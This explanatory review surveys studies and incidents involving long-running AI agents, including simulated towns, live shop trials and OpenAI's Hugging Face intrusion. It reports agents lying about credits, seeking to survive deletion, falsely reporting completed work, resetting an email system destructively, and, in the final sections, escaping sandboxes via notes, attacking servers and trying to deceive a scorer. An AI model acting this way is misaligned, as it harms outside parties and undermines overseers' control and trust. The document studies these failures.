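Akkil and colleagues counted completed punches, thefts and arsons as crimes. They give totals for the Claude and mixed towns. The other three totals come from Euronews (2026) and Avaz's *Užasavajuća simulacija otkrila pravu istinu*.

| Town | Agents alive at the end | Crimes | Voting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 10 | 0 | 332 votes on 58 proposals, 98% in favour |
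| Gemini | 10 | 683 | moderate number of votes, 55–85% in favour |
| Grok | 0 (all dead within four days) | 183 | few proposals, mostly approved |
| GPT-5-mini | 0 (all dead within seven days) | 2 | no votes |
| Mixed | 3 | 237 | most active, with support near 55% |

Published counts vary. Moneywise gives 204 crimes for the Grok town, for example.

Agents could die only by running out of energy or by a vote to remove them, so the 106 assaults that Avaz reports in the Grok town can have killed agents only indirectly. The 71 thefts may have mattered more, since an agent without credits can't recharge. GPT-5-mini's agents hardly broke the law but died anyway, because they neglected the actions that would have kept them alive.

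Although the Claude town had the best record on crime, it had the worst on honesty. Some of its agents told others that they had no credits left and would shut down without a gift, when the town's accounts showed that they still had credits. The researchers confirmed 18 such false claims in the Claude town, 7 in the mixed town, 4 in the Grok town and 3 in the Gemini town.

The researchers used a language model to flag possible lies and then checked each flag against the records. The check confirmed only 12 of the 28 flags in the mixed town and 5 of the 16 in the Gemini town. Some of the rejected flags were for agents who had truthfully reported a theft. A lie told to five agents counts as five, and all 29 flags in the Claude town came from about six episodes. Eleven of those flags concerned experiments in which agents deliberately spread false claims to see how others would react. The researchers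 excluded these, which left 18.

### The same model in different company

Akkil and colleagues also compared how each model behaved among copies of itself and in the mixed town. Crimes made up 4.6% of the Grok agents' actions in their own town and 0.4% in the mixed one. Gemini's rate fell from 5.3% to 4.2%, while GPT-5-mini's rose from 0.4% to 0.5% and Claude's from zero to 0.04%. The researchers call this "normative drift" and conclude that an agent's behaviour depends partly on the agents around it.

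Kade, an agent running on Claude, took 1,826 actions in the Claude town without breaking the law. In the mixed town, a Gemini agent called Flora set a series of fires that burned down Kade's home and the library twice each. On the tenth day, Kade threatened Flora and then stole from her twice.

If the effect is real, tests of a model among copies of itself can wrongly predict how it will behave among other models. The idea is plausible, but this evidence for it is thin. Claude's increase consists of three actions by Kade, one of which was a threat, and threats aren't on the study's list of crimes.

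The drop for Grok is much larger but harder to interpret. Grok played all ten roles in the Grok town but only three in the mixed town. None of those three was the "conflict mediator", which was instructed to "manufacture productive conflict", including through physical confrontation. The Grok town also lasted only four days. The presence of other models, the change in roles and the difference in duration could each account for part of the drop.

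Akkil and colleagues argue that the model matters more than the role, because the risk researcher broke the law in 0.07% of actions when it ran on Claude and 3.6% when it ran on Grok. But the first figure comes from the mixed town and the second from the Grok town, so the agents around the researcher changed along with its model. Agents running on the same model also differed a lot. The three Gemini agents in the mixed town had crime rates of 0.6%, 3.1% and 7.8%, and two of them, Flora and Mira, committed 216 of the town's 237 crimes. A cleaner experiment would rerun the mixed town with Flora on a different model and every other agent unchanged.

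### What the instructions encouraged

According to Emergence AI's *EMERGENCE WORLD*, the company gave agents "normally inappropriate actions such as arson" as tools. The instructions also gave agents a reason to use some of these tools, because each agent had a need called influence and the listed ways to restore it included punching and intimidating others. Immediately afterward, the instructions stated that physical violence was criminal. The arson tool's description called arson an extreme crime and limited the tool to a character "driven to destruction, revenge, or chaos".

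A language model could reasonably take this wording as an invitation to play a part. Its crimes may then be better evidence of how it writes a villain than of what it would do with a company's files. But agents in all five towns had the same tools and warnings, and the Claude agents never used the criminal tools in their own town. So the wording can't by itself explain why the towns differed, though it probably explains much of why there was so much crime.

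reamby, in *The World that deleted itself*, a personal essay, makes a similar objection. People were reporting the outcomes as findings about the models, but they were also findings about how those models performed in one particular world.

Akkil and colleagues ran each town several times and report that the overall outcome was consistent, but they print results from only one run of each and don't show how much the numbers varied. They chose cheaper models instead of each company's best. They also work for Emergence AI, which sells businesses help with building AI applications, so the finding that agents need careful management suits their employer. They did publish their prompts and logs, so outsiders can check the work. According to Avaz, Satya Nitta, the company's chief executive and one of the researchers, has said that the results don't directly forecast the real world.

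Counts of AI incidents can mix simulated harm with real harm. The OECD's *AI Agents Commit Virtual Arson and Self-Deletion in Long-Term Simulation* (2026) is an entry in a public monitor of AI incidents and hazards. "Hazard" is a fair label for a warning sign, but the arson happened only in a simulation. Anyone who uses such a database to estimate how often agents do harm would first have to remove entries like this one.

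### A second study with staged shocks

Emergence released a follow-up in September 2026. Barkley (2026) reports in *AI agents lied, stole and voted to 'kill' peers in simulated experiment* that it ran for 16 days in seven worlds. But Angelo (2026), in *AI agents collude to bypass guardrails, a new study shows*, counts eight simulations. This time the researchers staged shocks, including phishing attacks (messages that trick recipients into giving something away) and misinformation campaigns.

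In one scenario, agents accepted false information from other agents without checking it and voted to "kill" a member of the group. Actualno's *Нова притеснителна симулация* adds that the researchers spread a false claim that human lawmakers were about to close the agents' world. Agents that believed people might end the experiment looked for ways to survive deletion. The Grok world again ended on the fourth day, this time because the agents failed to cooperate and ran out of energy.

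The agents' language also changed. Those running on GPT-5.5 dropped grammar and shortened their messages, while Gemini 3.5 Flash agents in a shared world became wordy and full of jargon. Nitta said that his team was deeply worried because it didn't know why the agents communicated this way, and that he saw clear evidence that they were trying to be less transparent. That is a strong claim, since people who work together also develop abbreviations and jargon without meaning to hide anything, and shorter messages may be quicker to write. The researchers could test for concealment by telling some groups that people read their messages and others that nobody does, and then comparing the language.

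The shocks raise a similar problem. If agents vote to remove a colleague after a misinformation campaign, they might have done so anyway. Agents in the first study could already remove each other by vote, and that study had no staged shocks. A matching world without the campaign would show whether it made a difference, but press reports of the second study don't mention one. Barkley writes only that the results "purport to show" how agents handle such events.

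### Conventions that no agent preferred

A town with 120 tools and live news is hard to analyse because so much happens at once. Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025), in *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations*, used a much simpler game. Agents met in random pairs and each picked a name from a list, gaining points if the names matched and losing points if they didn't. Each agent remembered only its own last few rounds, and nobody told it that it belonged to a larger group.

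Groups of 24 to 200 agents settled on a single name. The groups favoured some names over others even when a single agent, tested before interacting with others, showed no preference.

For example, suppose that new agents choose between two names, A and B, with equal probability. Half of the first pairs will match, and those agents keep their name. The other half fail to match, and suppose that those agents then pick A 60% of the time. A's share in the second round is 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.6, or 55%. Agents now meet A more often than B, which gives them a reason to pick it, so its lead tends to grow. A test of new agents would not reveal the bias toward A, because it appears only after an agent fails to match.

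The work of Ashery and colleagues is the clearest experimental case of emergence among language-model agents. The names the agents settled on are harmless. But a group of agents that screens job applicants could develop a shared habit in the same way, and an audit that tests one fresh copy of an agent at a time would not detect it.

The researchers then added committed agents that used a different name whatever the others did. Once there were enough of them, the whole group switched to their name. The number needed varied widely with the model and with the group's original convention. A committed minority could also arise by accident, for example if an owner forgets to update some copies of an agent and they keep following an old rule.

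The game rewards agreement for its own sake, so conventions probably spread more easily in it than they would where one option is better. In a more realistic task, Google DeepMind set 100 agents to work on maths problems. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 472*, reports that some agents learned to cheat and that cheating then spread suddenly through the group. Other agents tried to counter the cheats but lacked the tools to stop them.

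### How an agent loses an instruction

Drift can also happen inside a single agent. A language model can read only a limited amount of text at once, and a long-running agent produces a lot of text. According to Actualno, the agents in the second Emergence study called their models more than 850,000 times and used almost 50 billion tokens (fragments of words), or nearly 59,000 per call. When the history no longer fits, the software usually replaces the older part with a summary, a process programmers call compaction.

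Suppose an owner tells an agent on the first day never to delete a file without asking. By the tenth day, the instruction is one line among thousands and the agent has not needed to delete anything, so a summary of its work could easily omit the rule. If that happens, the agent continues without it, and nothing in its remaining history shows that the rule existed.

Each summary may omit the instruction. If a summary keeps it 95% of the time, the chance that it survives 20 summaries is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. The arithmetic is the same as for repeated small risks, except that here one failure changes how the agent behaves from then on.

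In *Toward Measuring Structural Drift in LLM Communication Loops*, Hafez, Nazeri and Wei (2026) cite recent work that found such losses after compaction. They point out that information can disappear while every component still reports success. They didn't test this, because every message in the conversations they analysed reached the next step unchanged.

Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Multi-Agent Behavior Must Be Maintained, Not Merely Asserted*, treat this as one case of a wider problem that they call constraint drift. A safety rule drifts in their sense if people stated it at the start but it no longer governs what the agents do. They describe five kinds, with examples from programming agents:

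- Memory drift: a summary or a faulty recollection changes the rule. "Do not delete outside auth", where auth is the folder for login code, becomes "clean up irrelevant files".
- Authority drift: permission widens as one agent hands work to another. An agent that may only read files passes on the job, and the next one edits the settings of a live system.
- Information-flow drift: private material gets into messages, memory or requests to outside services. An agent might include a secret access key in a note to a colleague.
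- Accountability drift: the log records an action but not the evidence that anyone had authorised it.
- Utility-induced drift: an agent does better at its task by weakening a rule. For example, it deletes a failing test and then reports success.

These kinds overlap, as Li and colleagues acknowledge. For example, an agent that forgets a privacy rule may then leak a password. Not all are gradual, since a single careless handover can widen an agent's authority.

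The list is most useful for deciding where to look after something goes wrong. If an agent deletes the wrong folder, an investigator can ask whether the rule was missing from its summary, whether another agent had given it too much authority, or whether it had the rule but broke it to finish the job. The agent's final answer alone wouldn't distinguish these cases. But Li and colleagues are arguing for a position, and their examples illustrate what could happen without measuring how often it does.

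The remedy for rule-breaking depends on whether the agent has lost the rule or is ignoring it. Software can reinsert important rules at every step so that no summary can remove them, or check each action against rules stored outside the model. Reinserting a rule doesn't stop an agent that reads it and breaks it anyway. Fortune (2026) quotes the creators of Emergence World as writing that over long periods "agents do not simply follow static rules mechanically". Forgetting can't explain why agents stole there, because the software rebuilt each agent's instructions at every turn, including warnings about violence and a reminder that stealing was illegal.

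### Whether drift keeps growing

*Agent Drift* (Rath, 2026) reports the most alarming figures on drift. It combines 12 measures, such as how consistently agents answer and how often they disagree, into a stability index from 0 to 1. In Rath's results, stable systems succeeded on 87.3% of tasks and systems that had drifted succeeded on 50.6%. Drift became detectable after a median of 73 interactions. It also sped up, with the index falling by 0.08 points per 50 interactions at first and by 0.19 between the 300th and 400th.

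These results all come from simulation, not from deployed systems. Rath modelled the 847 simulated workflows on the "behavioral characteristics" of GPT-4 and two Claude models, and generated the labels for correct and incorrect work as part of the simulation. The 3 to 18 months they cover are also simulated. Rath says so in his abstract and describes what drift "could" do, but a reader who sees only the 42% fall in success could easily mistake it for a measurement.

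The numbers are also hard to reconcile. At the rates Rath gives, the index would lose 0.16 points in the first 100 interactions and 0.38 between the 300th and 400th, a total of 0.54 over those two periods. Yet the component that falls fastest loses only 46% over 500 interactions, or at most 0.46 points. The two results may come from different sets of workflows, but they give little support for any particular speed of decline. At most, the study shows that drift could accelerate if the study's assumptions hold.

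Dongre and colleagues (2025), in *Drift No More?*, measured drift as the gap between a model's next-word predictions and those of a reference model that kept to the goal of the conversation. In rewriting tasks and simulated conversations between customers and service agents, the gap settled around a stable level instead of growing without limit, and simple reminders of the goal reduced it.

Whether an agent's drift levels off depends on how strongly something corrects it. Suppose an agent picks up one unit of deviation each turn and corrects a fifth of the total. The deviation approaches five units, because a fifth of five is the one unit that each turn adds. If reminders raise the correction to a half, the deviation approaches two units. Without any correction, it grows forever. Rath's simulation behaves as if the correction weakens over time, while Dongre and colleagues found that it did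 not weaken. Theirs is the better evidence because they ran real models, but they studied single conversations, which are much shorter and simpler than months of work among other agents.

The evidence for drift in Emergence World is mixed. Akkil and colleagues describe the total number of crimes in the Gemini town as rising in almost a straight line. That would mean the daily rate was roughly constant, so the total grew through exposure, not drift. However, the language model used to flag violations produced about 37 flags a day in the first eight days and 80 a day in the last nine, which suggests drift. These flags were unchecked and include failed attempts and mere mentions of crimes, and agents have more crimes to mention as time goes on.

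Crime in the mixed town leveled off. The researchers suggest that it had reached its natural limit or that the agents had begun to restrain one another. A simpler possible explanation is that agents died. Seven of the ten did, and two agents had committed 91% of the crimes, so losing either of them would have reduced crime substantially. According to Avaz, one of those two eventually voted for her own deletion. The daily crime rate per surviving agent would help to distinguish these explanations.

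### Cause and frequency

Ashery and colleagues could show that interaction caused the bias in their naming game because they compared the same agents before and after the agents met. Akkil and colleagues changed only the model between four of their towns, so the differences between those towns must come from the models or from chance. Ruling out chance requires repeating the runs. The five towns produced 70,489 actions, but these amount to only five observations of whether a town collapses, because each agent reacted to what the others had already done.

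Detecting rare outcomes requires many more runs. If a town collapses in 5% of runs, a set of ten runs has about a 60% chance of containing no collapse. Emergence could do more runs by making the towns smaller and the simulations shorter, but then the slow effects that justify a 15-day simulation might never appear.

Even a thousand runs would show only how often agents commit arson in a simulated town where they have a tool for it. The rate outside the simulation depends on how many owners give their agents dangerous tools, what those agents' instructions encourage, and who else is on the network. The people who build a simulation have to choose all of these. Researchers have started to give up some of that control by leaving agents running on live email and chat.

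## Live trials of agents left running for days or months

In a live trial, researchers leave agents running with real email accounts, customers or money. They have less control than in a simulation because they can't script people's requests, and they usually keep the stakes low because any harm is real. Published trials have lasted from two weeks, with agents on a chat server, to about a year, with agents selling snacks.

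### Six agents and twenty researchers

Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026), in *Agents of Chaos*, ran six language-model agents around the clock and encouraged other researchers to break them. Twenty researchers took part over two weeks. Four agents used Kimi K2.5, a Chinese model, and two used Claude Opus 4.6. Each had an email account, access to the chat service Discord and its own virtual machine, on which it could run any command. The agents' software, OpenClaw, let them edit their own memory and instructions.

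The paper describes eleven cases, most of them deliberate attacks. In several, someone other than the owner misused an agent by persuading it to reveal private emails or delete files. Three cases are more relevant to unintended harm because the agents also did things nobody had asked for.

### A conversation that lasted nine days

In the first of these cases, two agents kept answering each other until their owner panicked and took one of them down. The loop was not actually endless, since a user had been prompting the agents every few messages. The researchers then tried to create an endless loop on purpose.

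Researchers asked an agent called Ash to watch its files until nothing changed. It correctly stopped after about three minutes. They then asked it to record the time of each check in the file it was watching, so that every check changed the file. Ash started two background programs that had no stopping condition and reported that the setup was complete. In a third attempt, an agent called Flux mistook its own chat messages for those of a second copy of itself and began publishing its source code so the two could compare code. It resolved the confusion after about six minutes.

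A researcher told Ash and Flux to answer each other's messages with a comment and a follow-up question. The two agents continued for at least nine days but used only about 60,000 tokens. Agents in the second Emergence World study used nearly as many in an average model call.

Each agent had been told to reply, so the length of this exchange isn't surprising. But the agents also designed a protocol for coordinating with each other, and Flux scheduled a job that would check for messages from Ash indefinitely. An owner who ended the conversation might not know about that job. As with the two background programs, a short request had created a process that could keep running after the request was done.

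### The secret and the email program

In another case, a researcher who was not Ash's owner emailed it a made-up password and asked it to keep the password secret. Ash revealed that the secret existed, though not what it was, and she then asked it to delete the email. Ash had no tool for deleting emails, but she kept pressing, and it eventually offered to reset its whole email account, which it called the "nuclear" option. She approved and then confirmed, and Ash wiped the email setup on its machine.

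After the reset, Ash could no longer use email, and its owner had to reinstall the program by hand. The reset also failed to protect the secret. Ash reported that the secret was gone, but the owner found the email still in the mailbox on the provider's website.

Shapira and colleagues compare this to the frame problem, a long-standing difficulty in AI of working out what an action will change and what it will leave alone. That explains part of the failure, but Ash also asked the wrong person to confirm a drastic action. It asked the person making the request instead of the owner, who would lose his email. A rule that agents must get approval for risky actions would not have helped unless it also specified whose approval counts.

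The effects continued after the reset. The next day the owner asked Ash to summarise the previous day and post about it, and Ash described the secret on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. Acquaintances then told the researchers that another agent had put Ash on a list of "arrests" for stealing credentials. Ash's mistake had therefore entered another agent's records through a channel unrelated to email.

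### How an unsafe practice can spread

The third case started when a researcher who didn't own Ash suggested that the two of them write rules for the chat server together. Ash saved a link to the document in its memory. The researcher could still edit the document and later added harmful instructions, which Ash followed when reminded to check the rules. It tried to get other agents to shut down, and it removed people from the server.

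That was a deliberate attack. But when other agents asked about the rules, Ash also shared the link and explained what the rules meant, which neither the researcher nor the document had told it to do. An agent that adopted the document would have been exposed to the same later edits. The paper shows the link reaching a second agent, Jarvis, but does not describe Jarvis acting on the rules, so the case shows only how an unsafe practice could spread.

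Useful knowledge spread the same way. An agent called Doug had learned to download research papers with help from people. A researcher prompted it to teach another agent, Mira. Doug's first instructions failed because Mira's machine had no browser and the website blocked its requests. The two agents compared their setups and found an address that worked.

Doug and Mira also helped each other resist an attack. The same researcher had asked both to move a file. Doug refused, but Mira complied. When their owner reminded them to check their emails, both posted summaries of their recent work in a shared channel. Doug noticed the pattern and warned Mira, who agreed to stop carrying out such requests.

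### Successes, and who started the actions

The agents passed several other tests, refusing to forge an email's sender address, alter stored emails directly or relay disguised instructions to other agents. One agent resisted more than 14 variations of the same approach.

Two agents also correctly rejected a stranger who claimed to be their owner and said that an impostor had taken over the owner's accounts. But they checked this by asking the owner's chat account to confirm its identity, and an impostor in control of that account would also have confirmed it. Each agent then treated the other's agreement as further support, though it added little because both relied on the same faulty check. A majority vote among programs with the same weakness has the same problem.

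Such successes are weaker evidence than the failures. Several researchers tried and failed to impersonate an owner before someone found a way that worked. Shapira and colleagues note that a failed attempt doesn't mean an attack is impossible, and they did not document every failed attempt.

The researchers also report that people started most of the agents' actions. OpenClaw had two features that let agents work unprompted: a check-in, every 30 minutes by default, and jobs scheduled for particular times. Both were unreliable during the study, and scheduled jobs often failed to start. Even after installing a newer version partway through the study, the researchers saw no agent use these features to pursue a longer goal without explicit instructions. Agents usually asked their owners what to do next, even when told to work on their own.

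The trial is therefore better evidence about agents that are always open to requests than about agents left alone. Its two-week length mattered mainly because it let memories, links and background programs accumulate and affect later requests.

### A shop run by an agent

Project Vend tested an agent in a single job for much longer. Anthropic, which develops Claude, ran it with Andon Labs, a firm that evaluates AI agents. In the first phase, described in Anthropic's *Project Vend*, Claude Sonnet 3.7 managed a small automated shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. The agent, called Claudius, dealt with its customers, all Anthropic employees, over the chat service Slack. It kept notes on matters such as cash balances because the shop's full history would not have fitted into the text the model could read at once.

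Claudius lost money. Employees talked it into giving discounts, giving items away, and selling tungsten cubes at a substantial loss. At one point it claimed to be a human wearing a blue blazer.

The discounts show how individually harmless decisions can add up. Suppose an item costs the shop $10 and sells for $13. A 25% discount lowers the price to $9.75, a loss of 25 cents, which hardly matters for one colleague. But if colleagues tell one another that asking works, the discounted price soon becomes the usual one, and the losses could ruin the shop even though Claudius treats each customer kindly.

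Anthropic's second *Project Vend* report (December 2025) covers the latest phase the company has described. Claudius ran first on Claude Sonnet 4.0 and later on 4.5, and had opened machines in New York and London. It could always see what it had paid for an item, compare suppliers' prices in a web browser and collect payment before ordering.

One of the most effective changes was a procedure that required Claudius to check the price and delivery date before answering a request. In the first phase, it had replied with a low price and an optimistic date. Prices rose and waits grew longer after the change, but the estimates were more realistic, and weeks with a negative profit margin became rare.

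It is hard to tell how much each change contributed, because Anthropic introduced the models, tools and instructions at overlapping times. It acknowledges that there was no clear boundary between the two phases. Customers had also grown tired of pressing for discounts, which may explain some of the improvement. Anthropic later handed control of Claudius to journalists at the *Wall Street Journal*, who tested the setups from both phases and found creative ways to get things for free. An agent that has adjusted to one group of people may still be vulnerable to a new one.

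Anthropic employees found other weaknesses. One claimed, without evidence, that a whole part of the company had voted for a particular name for the shop's chief executive. Claudius accepted the claim, treated the vote on a name as a vote on who should hold the job, and announced that an employee called Mihir had been elected. The people overseeing the project had to reverse this.

Claudius also made mistakes when nobody was obviously trying to cheat it. After a report of theft, it offered an employee work as a security guard for $10 an hour, although it had no authority to hire anyone and the wage was below California's minimum. It was also ready to agree in advance on a price for a large amount of onions until an employee pointed out that a 1958 US law bans such contracts. People stopped both plans, so the shop's results partly reflect their intervention.

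### What a supervisor added

Anthropic added a second agent, Seymour Cash, as chief executive to set targets and stop Claudius from being too generous. Discounts then fell by about 80%, and the number of free items halved.

However, Seymour approved requests to treat customers leniently about eight times as often as it denied them. It also tripled the number of refunds and doubled the number of store credits, which gave up the whole price of an item instead of part of it. Anthropic concluded that the shop may have started to make money despite having Seymour as its chief executive.

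A likely reason is that both agents ran on the same model, so a customer's story that persuaded Claudius would probably persuade Seymour too. A third agent, Clothius, was more successful. It had a separate job, making custom clothing and other merchandise, which left Claudius to concentrate on food and drink.

Adding the supervisor also created a new problem. Staff sometimes arrived in the morning to find that Claudius and Seymour had been chatting all night and had drifted from business to "eternal transcendence". In one exchange, the agents congratulated each other on a session of 12 hours and 47 minutes.

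This is better evidence of emergent harm than the nine-day conversation between Ash and Flux, because nobody at Anthropic tried to create a loop. The company wanted its two agents to discuss strategy, but each agent's enthusiastic replies encouraged more from the other. Firmer instructions eventually solved the problem. The harm was small, but two agents that approve payments could also reinforce each other's mistakes overnight.

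### Larger businesses and forgotten rules

Andon Labs has continued to expand these trials. Its *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) reported seven vending machines, six language models, more than 500 users and over $14,000 in sales. In 2026 the company opened Andon Market, a shop in San Francisco managed by an agent called Luna. According to Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026), Luna received $100,000 and a corporate card, and the founders wanted to learn what it could and couldn't handle.

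Stan (2026) reports in *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* that Luna wrote an attendance policy for the staff and then lost track of it. One worker was late for 17 of 23 shifts. For months, Luna gave warnings and arranged more training but took no action under the worker's contract. Andon Labs finally asked it to search its memory for its own rules and consider whether the worker was still suitable. Luna then recommended dismissal, which people at the company reviewed and carried out.

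An agent can therefore stop following a rule that is still in its memory. Saving more notes would not have helped Luna, because nothing prompted it to look at them. A reminder after every late arrival to check the policy might have helped.

*Anthropic's office launched an AI-run vending machine* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes a related failure in a shorter trial. About 25 editors and reporters at *Fortune* asked an Andon Labs agent to buy supplies for a conference. With dozens of requests arriving at once, the agent lost track of several orders and recorded that it had obtained items when it hadn't. It then ordered everything the night before the event, and the supplies only just arrived in time.

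Ash had also reported a success that never happened. Such reports are particularly harmful over long periods because an agent may later read its own false note as fact. Checking the notes against outside records, such as a supplier's receipts, would catch errors that rereading the notes would miss.

Another reason to read these accounts carefully is that Andon Labs chooses which episodes to publicise, and an AI that fires someone attracts more attention than one that orders too many candles. Barmann (2026), in *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human*, describes Andon Market as having no clear purpose beyond marketing the company behind it. That may be too harsh, since the forgotten policy is an informative failure.

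### Agents working side by side

AI Village, run by the project AI Digest since April 2025, gives agents from several companies their own computers and a shared chat, and sets them goals such as raising money for charity. AI Digest reports that Claude agents sent roughly 300 emails to charities and games journalists over about two weeks. Most contained false statements, and the agents had invented most of the addresses, so many of the emails could not have reached anyone. At Christmas 2025, agents asked to perform acts of kindness sent unsolicited thanks to a well-known programmer, who was furious. The operators then told the agents not to send unsolicited emails.

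The agents in AI Village bothered strangers by email, though nobody intended it. They had ordinary email accounts and goals that sounded harmless. One misguided thank-you note is a minor nuisance, but thousands of agents behaving the same way could fill the inbox of anyone whose address is public.

Moltbook is much larger, with 2.6 million registered agents in its first weeks, according to Shapira and colleagues. Bau Lab's *OpenClaw AI Agents*, a page from the laboratory behind their study, describes a serious spam problem on the network. Websites often block spam with puzzles meant to keep out bots, but that doesn't work on a site meant for bots.

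There are far fewer independent participants than registered agents. Early in 2026, researchers at the security company Wiz found that about 17,000 people were behind the 1.5 million agents then registered. It is also unclear how many posts the agents made without being prompted by a person. Ash's post about the secret, for example, followed a request from Ash's owner.

*The Moltbook Illusion* (Ning Li, 2026) tries to measure human influence on agents from the timing of their posts. OpenClaw wakes an agent at regular intervals, so an agent left alone should post fairly regularly, while a person who steps in disrupts that rhythm. By this measure, only a minority of active agents looked autonomous, and a larger group looked influenced by people. None of the viral episodes Li examined, including apparent claims of consciousness, came from a clearly autonomous agent.

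This is good evidence against treating those episodes as spontaneous. It doesn't give the exact share of content that people steered, because timing is an indirect sign. A person can write instructions that an agent follows on a regular schedule, and technical faults can make an autonomous agent post irregularly.

Another study of the network, *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (2026), found that agents adapted very little to those they interacted with. Agents in the simulated naming game did adapt to each other. The difference may be that agents on Moltbook had little reason to agree.

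### Missing counts and human comparisons

Live trials are best at finding failures that no designer would have thought to test for, such as an all-night conversation about transcendence or an agent appearing on another agent's list of arrests. One clear case is enough to show that a failure is possible. Shapira and colleagues relied on this reasoning and did not try to estimate failure rates.

As with accident reports, calculating a failure rate would require counting the occasions on which nothing went wrong. The people in these trials were also unusual. Researchers and journalists who set out to break an agent will probably find more faults than ordinary customers would, but a patient criminal with money at stake might find faults they missed.

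The trials also don't show whether an agent does better or worse than a person in the same job. Lichtenberg reports that Lukas Petersson, a co-founder of Andon Labs, told *Fortune* he didn't think humans could do much better than the vending machine agent. Petersson also told reporters that a human boss would probably have dismissed the late worker at the San Francisco shop much sooner. Both claims are plausible, but Project Vend had no matching shop with a human manager. A fair comparison would give a person the same stock, budget and customers, and would hide which shop the agent ran, because employees who enjoy tricking Claudius might not trick a colleague.

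## Reports on agents that acted outside their limits in 2026

In 2026, several AI companies discovered that agents they were training or testing had reached people and websites unrelated to their work. In the largest case, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets, between 11 and 13 July while trying to pass a test. The behaviour behind the attack had been developing since May, helped by messages that remained after the agents that wrote them had stopped running.

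### Notes in a shared store

OpenAI's agents usually worked in sandboxes, which are isolated virtual computers, and most were not supposed to contact one another. They installed software from an internal package store, and many shared one login. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* traces the first message to two blocked tasks. On 8 May an agent received a spreadsheet task that was accidentally impossible because it depended on online files the agent couldn't open. The agent tried to reach the internet through the package store, failed, and happened to leave a file there.

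On 12 May another agent that was missing a file deliberately left a note: "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!" By the next day other agents had found such notes and were adding their own. The shared login already allowed this, so they didn't need to break into anything. Notes stayed in the store after their authors' tasks had ended, so agents that never ran at the same time could still influence each other.

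By 26 May some agents had reached the internet, partly by using information from the notes. An internal team noticed the notes and the internet access around that time. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, and responders traced it to a test whose agents were using the store as a message board. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the test. A week later the agents' traffic overloaded the store and it went down.

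OpenAI rebuilt the store, which also wiped the notes, and restarted its tests on 7 July. The leaders handling the outage did not know how much the message board mattered. On 8 July, agents found a different way to leave notes in the rebuilt store and began exchanging them again.

Training may explain why the exchange returned so quickly. The agents that restarted it ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had trained while the first message board was active, and wiping the store could not remove anything the model had learned. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that unauthorised communication became more common during a training run that contributed to this model. But a capable agent that is stuck and has access to a shared store may also think of leaving a note without any such training.

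### The attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI invited two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to study the agents' behaviour. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents used the main message board between 8 and 13 July, sending more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of these agents joined the attack. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, so most never took part in it.

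The board let one agent continue another's work. About ten hours after an agent started the board, a newcomer with the same task found it, and the first agent gave the newcomer a file of unfinished research. The newcomer then assigned jobs to hundreds of other agents, which often passed parts of those jobs on. In a random sample of 30 agents, nine had received work that originated with the newcomer.

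On 10 July an agent found login details that Hugging Face users had exposed publicly, and it shared them on the board. Over the next three days, agents ran code on 41 of the company's servers and downloaded four private collections of code. Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI did not notice suspicious activity on its own network until 19 July. By then, agents had also gained control of one of its research clusters. OpenAI connected the two events a day later.

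### Tasks without a solution

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test that requires an agent to break into software through a given weakness and retrieve hidden data. The test has 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had solved before the incident. These unsolved tasks made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that came up on the message board, according to OpenAI. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to appear there as a solved one.

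Some of these tasks really were impossible, because the weakness described in them could not be used to break in. The test's developers had not intended this, but it can be hard to tell whether a weakness is usable. METR found that the agents that looked for ways to cheat had usually been given one of these impossible tasks.

Within hours of starting the board, the agents worked out how to produce the hidden data without solving anything. They could have submitted it and stopped, but their written reasoning shows that they expected the scorer to check how they had obtained it. They therefore looked for ways to deceive the scorer, and attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. OpenAI's version of the scorer made no such check, so the attack gained the agents nothing on the test.

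### The dispute over causes

Fried and Sabin (2026) report in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* that many security experts think basic controls could have prevented a lot of these incidents. The Hugging Face case supports this view. The package store did not keep its users apart, some tasks were broken, and OpenAI had not applied its monitoring of agents' written reasoning to these tests. Staff had also seen the message board twice before the July outage without stopping the work. Knight Capital similarly failed to act on information it already had, in 97 unread emails.

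These mistakes allowed the agents to act as they did, but OpenAI attributes their attempts partly to reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behaviour earned a reward. During one training run that contributed to the research model, agents increasingly searched for hidden files and tested the limits of their tools, and training then reinforced this. A specialist interviewed by SecurityWeek about a related incident described a similar side effect, in which agents trained not to give up early keep trying as long as they can see any remaining option.

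Agents also worked on problems that were not their own, which persistence doesn't explain. METR found that some risked failing their own tasks in order to produce information for the group, and that the group reached goals no agent could have reached alone. Agents also took instructions from one another. In a case OpenAI describes, an agent recognised that Hugging Face was outside its task and paused. Another agent then posted "GO" on a shared board with a six-minute deadline, and the first treated this as permission. Other agents read the board, called the attack unethical and left.

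Supporters of each explanation can accept most of the facts behind the others, but they would fix different things first. Separate logins would have closed this channel but would not have stopped the agents described in collusion.wiki's *Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board*, which left about 18,000 posts on a small German wiki run by volunteers. The researchers who found the posts believe these agents came from OpenAI but were a separate group from those that attacked Hugging Face. If they are right, agents coordinated through two unrelated channels, one of which OpenAI did not own.

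The cryptographer Matthew Green sees the same danger outside the laboratory, where instructions could spread like a computer worm between agents with different owners, through email or shared documents. He is quoted by Willison (2026), a programmer who collects such incidents on his blog.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, argues that OpenAI wrongly sees the problem as mostly prosaic. OpenAI does have evidence that ordinary safeguards matter. In this test, giving agents the software and instructions it uses for customers could reduce their tendency to compromise infrastructure more than a hundredfold.

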